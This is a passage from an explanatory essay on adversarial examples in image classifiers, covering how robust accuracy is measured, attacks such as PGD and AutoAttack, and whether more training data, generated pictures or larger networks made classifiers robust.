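# Did More Data, Larger Models or New Architectures Make Image Classifiers Robust to Adversarial Attack?

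## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and what was predicted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which are layered functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure goes through labelled pictures many times and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

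An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while people still see the original object. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack has altered them, and for most networks it is far lower. Many people who worked on AI expected the gap to close as datasets and networks grew. Checking whether it did takes some care, because a classifier can look robust when it has only been tested against weak attacks.

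### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a good classifier should give the same label to two pictures that nobody can tell apart. For a picture x, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, that made the network give x + r that label while keeping x + r a valid picture. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. AlexNet, the network that had won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, labelled a random selection of photographs correctly before the changes and as ostriches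 afterwards.

Two of their experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, suggested that the result was not an accident. In one, they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits. A classifier still got half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, even though the changes to those were far smaller. In the other, they trained separate networks on each half of the 60,000 training images. They computed adversarial examples against a network from one half, enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, and tested a network from the other half on the results. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Before the changes were enlarged, it misclassified only 5.9%, so the two networks shared the weakness only in part. Computing an attack on one model and applying it to another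 is now called a transfer attack.

The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is a very small distance from a real one and makes the network give a wrong output. The usual measure of distance has changed, however. A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. The most common one caps the change to each pixel value separately. This cap is called the ℓ∞ budget and is written ε.

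Digital pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most eight. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Few people would notice changes this small, but the attacker can choose them together across the whole picture. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in total.

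In a toy example, a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.017. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value in the direction that raises the total. Changes of the same size then shift it by 0.96, about 55 times as much. Real networks are not this simple. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that linear classifiers have the problem too, although many people had thought it was specific to deep networks.

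### Attack and defence as one optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's task and the defender's task into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The change to the picture is δ, and the condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. 𝔼 averages over pictures and labels from the distribution D. The outer minimisation is the defence, which finds the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. Without the "max" and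 with δ set to zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL is positive if raising the value would raise the loss and negative if raising it would lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets the length of the step. The projection Π clips any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. If the red value of 120 starts unchanged and its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128.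 The fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. In practice the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, and the sign can flip between steps.

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a related attack that needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε.

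Adversarial training uses PGD to attack the current network on each batch of training pictures, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. Because this changes the network, the procedure generates new attacks for the next batch. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

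The method only makes sense if PGD finds changes close to the worst. Mądry and colleagues checked by running it from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and attacked it in several ways:

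| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer of PGD from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Transfer of PGD from a separate, adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

At the time, 45.8% was remarkably high. The training that produced it also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

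### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Every row of that table tests the same network. Someone who tried only FGSM would overestimate its robustness by ten points, and someone who tried only the weakest transfer attack would think the problem was nearly solved.

A classifier is robust on a picture only if no permitted change fools it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack can prove that a picture is vulnerable, but its failure proves very little, because a different attack might succeed. Every published robust accuracy that is measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and how tight the bound is depends on the attacker's skill. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, similarly note that an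 attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that none can.

They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but left the classifier as fallible as before. For example, a defence might first pass each picture through a cleaning step that changes it very little but has no derivative. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the classifier scores well. To attack such a defence, they ran the picture through the cleaning step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the step were not there, which is accurate enough over many iterations. With this and two related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The nine also included PGD-based adversarial training, whose claims held up.

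Some of these failures can occur without a deliberate trick. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that PGD can fail because a network is very confident. When the probability of the correct label is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant may therefore make it appear robust without changing its predictions.

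AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the usual loss and the other using a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only random trials and the network's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

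Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A defence by Pang and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 89.5% against the PGD version with the usual loss and zero against the version with the new loss. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. PGD had come close to the worst case for that network, as its makers had argued, but it gave almost no information about the robustness of some others.

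RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks defended classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes. It also records when another attack lowers a model's accuracy further. Its organisers exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, random predictions or an internal optimisation loop, because standard attacks don't reliably measure their robustness. They also concede that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since real attackers can rotate or recolour a picture.

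According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers cannot tell from the ranking alone how much clean accuracy a model lost in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the loss is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

### Worst case and average case

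"Robustness" can also refer to how well a model handles natural distribution shift, a change in the test images that nobody optimised against the model, such as new photographs from another source, drawings in place of photographs, blur or snow. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for common image corruptions, where the score is accuracy averaged over types and severities of corruption.

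A classifier can have excellent average accuracy and still fail in the worst case. If exactly one in a million permitted changes to a picture fools it, random testing would put its accuracy on that picture at 99.9999%, but an attacker who can find that change reduces it to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described this situation when they called adversarial examples "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. Good results on sketches or blurred photographs are therefore useful, but they are weak evidence of robustness to attack.

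### Two views of what the examples mean

On the narrow-defect view, adversarial examples are a local flaw of current vision models that better models will not have, and they reveal little about AI systems in general. There is a reasonable case for this. The alterations are carefully contrived, and the most effective ones require access to the model's weights. Human vision seems to lack the flaw, so recognising objects does not require it. Much early work also explained the examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional inputs or by chance patterns in limited training data. If that explanation is right, robustness can be repaired separately from everything else.

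On the general-failure view, adversarial examples are a sign of a gap between what training rewards and what people intend. Training rewards correct labels on pictures like those in the dataset, while people want the classifier to respond to the object shown, such as a frog. These usually lead to the same label, and an attack finds pictures where they don't. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of this view, concluding that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. The idea has also reached people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In the title of a 2024 post included on LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples (AI)* page, Stanislav Fort calls the vision problem "a baby version of general AI alignment".

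In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not see and tiny changes can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. As evidence, they built a training set in which every picture looked mislabelled to people, because only an adversarial change linked it to its label. Networks trained on this set still classified normal test pictures well.

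This account is widely accepted but incomplete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but mostly don't affect others trained the same way from different random starting weights. They then applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. The network classified about 86% of these examples correctly again, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Some adversarial examples therefore do seem to be specific to one set of weights, and these make up a sizeable share when the budget is very small. With larger budgets, PGD mostly exploits patterns in the data.

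### The expectation and its two versions

The clearest record of the expectation comes from people who disagreed with it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 essay, the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that the AI safety community had often assumed adversarial robustness would be solved naturally as systems grew more capable and general. The essay doesn't name anyone who held this view, and it refers to the safety community rather than machine learning as a whole. It is decent evidence that the assumption was common in that community, but it doesn't show how many people shared it.

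FAR.AI also set out the argument that adversarial examples may be an artefact of systems that are not yet good enough. On this view, a system that matches human performance will have learned representations at least as good as a person's, and so will be no easier to fool than a person. The essay's main counterexample was a superhuman Go program that lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it. But FAR.AI acknowledged that greater capability often does improve robustness. It gave what it called subjective probabilities of 20% that someone would solve the problem before the arrival of "transformative" AI, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would.

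"Scale will fix it" can mean two things. The first is that a network with enough data, sufficient size or a better architecture will become robust as it becomes more accurate, even if it never sees an attacked image in training. The second is that scale will close the robustness gap when developers combine it with adversarial training. The assumption FAR.AI reported is closer to the first.

Mądry and colleagues were early supporters of the adversarial-training version of the prediction. They called their CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but expected larger networks to improve it, and wrote that pursuing the approach further "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset". Part of their reasoning was geometric. To label a picture correctly under every permitted change, a network must keep the whole box of nearby pictures on the right side of its decision boundary, and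 a boundary that bends around all those boxes is more complicated than one that only separates the pictures themselves. Their experiments supported this reasoning, since small networks gave every picture the same label under PGD training, while the worst-case loss fell steadily as the networks grew.

In the same experiments, larger networks trained only on unaltered pictures also withstood one-step attacks better, particularly with small budgets. This is only slight encouragement for ordinary training, because one-step attacks are weak and the paper starts from the observation that ordinary training often fails to produce robust models. Two years later, Ilyas and colleagues came close to denying the ordinary-training prediction. They wrote that adversarial vulnerability "will remain an issue" as long as nothing in training discourages a model from using the fragile patterns. On their account,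 more data of the same kind is no cure, because the fragile patterns do predict the label and a better learner would tend to find them.

If ordinary training is enough, the accuracy of models trained without adversarial examples, measured under an attack at least as strong as AutoAttack, should rise towards their clean accuracy. If adversarial training needs only scale, the gap between clean and robust accuracy should narrow as adversarially trained models get larger and train on more data, and it should narrow fast enough to close at an affordable cost.

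## More training data

A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training pictures and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. It learned to label nearly all of the training pictures correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its clean accuracy on the test pictures was about 87%, so robustness carried over to new pictures much less well than ordinary accuracy did.

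A large difference between training and test results usually means that a network was trained on too few examples. Most researchers working on defences had assumed that a training set large enough for accuracy was also large enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that robustness required more data, and that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might be too few.

### A problem where robustness provably needs more examples

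They proved that this can happen, using a deliberately simple model. A "picture" is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. An unknown list θ\*, whose entries have a typical size of 1, is the centre of class +1, and −θ\* is the centre of the other class. Each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise:

$$x = y\,\theta^{*}+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$$

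Here c is a small constant. If d is 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and c is ½, the noise in each entry is nearly four times as large as the signal.

One labelled example is nevertheless enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner stores ŵ = yx, multiplies each new picture by ŵ entry by entry, adds the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Over d entries, the signal adds up to about d. The noise mostly cancels and typically comes to about σ²√d, which is c²d. With c = ½, the signal is four times the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this classifier has an error rate of at most 1%.

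But an attacker can move every entry by ε against the sign of ŵ, which shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of ŵ. Since ŵ is mostly noise, this sum is roughly σd, and the attack overwhelms the signal once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in ŵ to σ/√n, so the attack fails if n is larger than roughly ε²σ², or a constant times ε²√d. For ε from ¼d^(−1/4) to ¼, the exact theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 1% when n ≥ Cε²√d, where C is a constant.

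A cleverer learner could hardly manage with fewer. For any learning algorithm at all, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically guessing, if

$$n \le C'\,\frac{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

The proof assumes that θ\* was drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. After n examples, what a learner knows about θ\* is described by another Gaussian, whose centre z̄ is a shrunken version of the average of yx. To the learner, new pictures from class +1 therefore follow a Gaussian centred on z̄, and those from class −1 follow an equally wide Gaussian centred on −z̄. The attacker subtracts z̄ from the pictures in class +1 and adds it to those in class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

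This attack is within the budget as long as no entry of z̄ is larger than ε. The entries have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times the standard deviation. Requiring this largest entry to be below ε, with σ² proportional to √d, gives the bound. The attacker uses a single change for each class, and the same change works against every learner, so transfer attacks exist even in this simple setting.

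The theorems leave the constants unspecified. The following values of √d therefore show only how the requirement grows with picture size, and are not numbers of pictures:

| Dataset | Values per picture (d) | √d | √d / ln d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 28 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 55 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 388 | 33 |

With the same budget and constants, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would multiply the training data required by about seven under the upper bound and about five under the lower bound.

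This result is not a forecast for real datasets. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates it for problems where ordinary learning takes n₀ examples rather than one. Robust learning then takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, but only if √(d/n₀) is much larger than 1/ε². The largest attack budget ε in the paper's analysis is ½, so for pictures with 3,072 values n₀ would have to be far below 192. Ordinary learning on CIFAR-10 takes more examples than that. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019), ordinary classifiers trained on as few as 500 CIFAR-10 pictures had error rates of up to 48%.

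Schmidt and colleagues mention two other reasons why real classifiers may need less data than the theorem implies. Real pictures may be less noisy than the model assumes, and a learner may start with useful prior knowledge, such as the assumptions built into a convolutional network. The theorem's main contribution is to show that a learner can be highly accurate and still completely vulnerable only because it has seen too few examples.

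### Nonlinear classifiers and the experiments

In their second model, every entry of a picture is either +1 or −1 and matches the class centre with a probability slightly above one half. One training example is again enough for accuracy, but a linear classifier needs far more to be robust, on the order of √d at values of ε where it can be robust at all. A nonlinear classifier can first round every entry to +1 or −1. If ε is below 1, rounding removes the attack completely, so one example is enough for robustness too. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of data and on the classifier.

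MNIST resembles this second model, because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. With ε = 0.1, this change came close to the best published results. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Many early defences had been tested mainly on MNIST, which is an unusually easy case.

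They also trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD and, for each subset and test budget, kept the best result across training budgets and network sizes. A given accuracy always took many more pictures to reach under attack than without one. On SVHN, the only one of the three with more pictures than ordinary training needed, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

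### Adding pictures without labels

This made a larger training set the obvious thing to try, but labelling pictures is expensive. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues independently noticed that most of the extra pictures may not need labels. Robustness requires a classifier's output to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, and training can encourage that without the correct label. Both groups proved versions of this for the Gaussian model. In Carmon and colleagues' version, n₀ labelled examples are enough if the learner also has unlabelled ones. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the fully supervised guarantee requires labelled ones, but that factor doesn't grow with d.

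Their procedure for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled pictures.
2. Search 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 comes, for suitable additions. A separate network, trained to recognise the ten classes and a "none of these" class, scores the candidates. The 50,000 best for each class go into the new set, except any that closely resemble a test picture.
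3. Label these 500,000 pictures with the classifier from step 1. Such machine-made labels are known as pseudo-labels.
4. Adversarially train a new network on all 550,000 pictures.

For the last step they used the loss from TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training:

$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

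The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's predicted probabilities, and β sets its weight. The second term does not include the label y, so unlabelled pictures are useful here.

The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Carmon and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the added pictures. These tests predate AutoAttack, so both robust figures are probably somewhat too high. The SVHN dataset comes with 531,000 extra labeled pictures, so the team could use it to check how much the missing labels mattered. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy on SVHN was 75.3% without the extra pictures, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels.

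Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by less than ten points even when they gave random wrong labels to half of the added pictures. They explain this by dividing a network's errors under attack into those it makes without an attack and those that occur because small changes to a picture change its prediction. The second kind is much more common on test pictures, and reducing it doesn't depend on accurate labels.

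Their main result, however, is a warning about how to measure such gains. They report that robust accuracy rose from 52.58% to 56.30% under MultiTargeted, the strongest attack they knew, but the better network was also about three times as deep. At the original depth, adding 200,000 pictures raised robust accuracy only to 53.35%, a gain of 0.77 points. Under a weaker attack, the gain at the same depth appeared to be 5.07 points.

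A later comparison supports the idea more firmly because it keeps the architecture fixed. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites a network that reached 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional real pictures, a gain of 8.7 points.

Suitable real pictures soon ran out. Uesato and colleagues got worse results with 500,000 added pictures than with 200,000. Robust accuracy dropped to 48.99%, lower than with no added pictures, and clean accuracy fell by more than seven points. They blamed pictures that didn't belong to any of the ten classes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that, with more careful selection, going from 200,000 to 500,000 pictures added 1.83 points, but a million were no better than half a million. Pictures ranked lower in the selection are less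 likely to show one of the ten classes, such as a frog or a truck. In Carmon and colleagues' theory, irrelevant pictures increase the number of relevant ones that a learner needs. By 2021, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had also withdrawn the collection over offensive content, which made real pictures harder to obtain.

### Adding generated pictures

Researchers next got pictures from generative models, which are networks trained to produce new pictures resembling a given collection. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) and the 2021 paper by Gowal and colleagues all used such pictures, and diffusion models worked best in all three. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture.

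Gowal and colleagues' procedure is similar to Carmon and colleagues', but it uses a generator instead of the web search. They train the generator and an ordinary classifier on the same 50,000 pictures. They then generate a million new pictures, label them with the classifier, and adversarially train a new network on the mixture. The architecture that had reached 57.14% robust accuracy reached 63.58% with a million generated pictures. It reached 66.10% with a hundred million and longer training, slightly more than with the additional real pictures.

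Gowal and colleagues argue that the generated pictures help, even though the generator has seen only the original training set, because they are varied and fill gaps between the original pictures. To test this, they found the nearest neighbour of each added picture in the feature space of another network. For pictures made with mixup, a common technique that blends existing pictures, the nearest neighbour was an original training picture 90% of the time. For pictures from the diffusion model, it was a training picture 29% of the time and a test picture, which the generator had never seen, just as often.

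How much of the range of real pictures a generator covers seems to matter more than how realistic its pictures look. StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, scored better than the diffusion model on FID, the standard measure of how closely generated pictures match real ones. But on a smaller network that averaged 54.44% robust accuracy without added pictures, StyleGAN2's pictures raised accuracy to 58.17%, compared with 60.73% for the diffusion model's. Even coloured blurs, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for an ideal classifier with unlimited capacity, generated pictures are as good as real ones if the classifier that labels them is accurate, the generator doesn't produce adversarial examples against that classifier, and every realistic picture has some chance of appearing. For real networks,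 which have limited capacity, a generator closer to the true distribution helps more.

Some of the improvement did not require generated pictures. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached 60.07% robust accuracy by cutting up and recombining the original pictures and averaging the network's weights during training. Adding a hundred million generated pictures raised that figure by about six points.

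*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but replaced the 2020 diffusion model with one from 2022. People could not tell the two models' pictures apart, but the newer model's pictures had a better FID. Training with 50 million of the newer pictures raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 70.69% and clean accuracy to 93.25%. No earlier adversarially trained network had passed both 70% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy without outside data. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures in 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from the previous best of 34.64% to 42.67%.

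The next table shows how the benefit depends on the number of images for a smaller network. Every row used the same number of training steps, so the gains come from greater variety, not from more computation. The two robust accuracy columns show the best result during training and the result at the end.

| Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
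| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without extra training pictures, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks early and then falls by nine points while it keeps rising on the training pictures, which is called robust overfitting. Adding around half a million generated pictures eliminates it and raises robust accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the next 49.5 million. Between one million and 50 million, each doubling adds about 0.2 points.

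Wang and colleagues think the network was too small to use all the data. Longer training partly supports this, since the same architecture reached 67.3% with 20 million pictures, larger batches and six times as many passes. More data therefore helps a network more when it has more capacity and training time, and later work on scaling laws varied these quantities together.

The data used to train the generator also matters. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, adversarial training without added pictures gave a robust accuracy of 21.56%. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator only on Tiny ImageNet, adding a million generated pictures raised this to 23.40%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.30%. Generated pictures helped even without outside data, but most of the 31.30% model's gain came from real pictures outside Tiny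 ImageNet.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a picture, as an extra signal in the classifier's adversarial training. The paper reports that these representations are themselves partly robust, and that using them consistently improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This improvement adds to the one from training on generated pictures.

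### When more data widens the gap

In theory, more training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained classifiers and ordinary ones, contrary to the conventional expectation that it would shrink the gap. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for both Gaussian and Bernoulli models like those of Schmidt and colleagues, and worked out if and when the gap eventually starts to shrink. They saw the same effect in experiments with linear regression. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) adds that more data can help, hurt, or produce a "double descent", in which the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again.

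An example with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature has a class signal of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner averages yx, the label times the feature value, over its training examples to get an estimate u. It then chooses the weight w between −1 and 1 that minimises the worst-case loss −wu + ε|w|. It uses the feature if |u| > ε, and otherwise sets w to zero and guesses. If ε is 0.7, the attacker can reverse the signal, so a robust learner should ignore the feature.

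With only four examples, the estimate is so noisy that the robust learner often uses the feature, even though it is useless under attack. Its clean accuracy averages 56%, compared with 63% for an ordinary learner. With 100 examples, the estimate is accurate enough that the robust learner almost always ignores the feature. Its clean accuracy drops to about 50%, while the ordinary learner's rises to 69%, so the gap nearly triples. If ε is 0.3, the feature remains useful under attack, and with enough examples both learners approach 69%.

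The effect in this example occurs when the attack budget exceeds the signal of a feature that is useful without an attack. Chen and colleagues' result concerns accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it doesn't contradict the gains in robust accuracy. The effect has not dominated at the usual budget on CIFAR-10, where Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled pictures and Wang and colleagues' generated ones raised both kinds of accuracy. Irrelevant pictures better explain the cases where adding data did harm on CIFAR-10.

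### How much robustness the data bought

Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy with the same architecture that reached 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a gain of 13.6 points. They also trained for longer and changed several settings, so the extra data doesn't account for the whole gain. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 93.25%, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed by much less, from 28.2 points to 22.6.

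Other datasets gained less. Gowal and colleagues compared robust accuracy with and without generated pictures on five of them, using a million pictures for the first four and five million for ImageNet:

| Dataset (budget) | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 57.14% | 63.58% | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.5 |
| SVHN (8/255) | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.1 |
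| Tiny ImageNet (8/255) | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.9 |

The gain on ImageNet may have been small because the dataset already contains more than a million pictures, and because convincing pictures of 1,000 classes at a higher resolution were harder to generate in 2021. CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, so its large improvements are a poor guide to how much another million pictures would help on other datasets.

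All of these gains came from networks that were adversarially trained on the added images. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training on the same 500,000 pseudo-labeled images, the network's clean accuracy rose 0.4 points to 96.4%, but its robust accuracy was zero.

In the Gaussian model, more data is enough to make a classifier robust, even though the learner simply averages the examples and never sees an attack. This works because a typical entry has a class signal of about 1 while the attacker's budget is at most ¼, so the attacker can weaken the signal but rarely reverse it. Real pictures also contain the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and ordinary training does not penalise a network for using them, however many pictures are added. Adversarial training does, but only near the training pictures, which is why it benefits so much from having more of them.

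## Larger models

Mądry's group argued that a classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary to be robust than to be accurate. If so, a network can be large enough to be accurate but too small to be robust, and adding weights should make it more robust.

### Networks that are too small

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a budget of ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its third. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and adversarially trained a network at each size. Most of the weights connect the second layer to the third, so each doubling roughly quadruples the total, from about 13,000 weights in the smallest network to about 200,000 after two doublings and three million after four.

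The smallest networks gave every picture the same label, which is right about 10% of the time with ten digits. Ordinary training could have made them accurate, so they lacked the capacity to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the accuracies off the published chart. Robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 weights and reaches about 95% at around three million.

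Size was necessary here but not sufficient. After ordinary training, a network with three million weights had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which a single FGSM step cut to 6.4%. The 95% figure also somewhat overstates robustness. An adversarially trained network of that size scored 93.2% against 40-step PGD, but only 89.3% when the attack took 100 steps and started from 20 random points.

On MNIST, larger models may use some of their extra capacity to learn to round pixels to black or white, the step that Schmidt and colleagues built into their network by hand.

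### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, made networks larger by adding layers. They used ResNets, which can be trained even when very deep because each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers.

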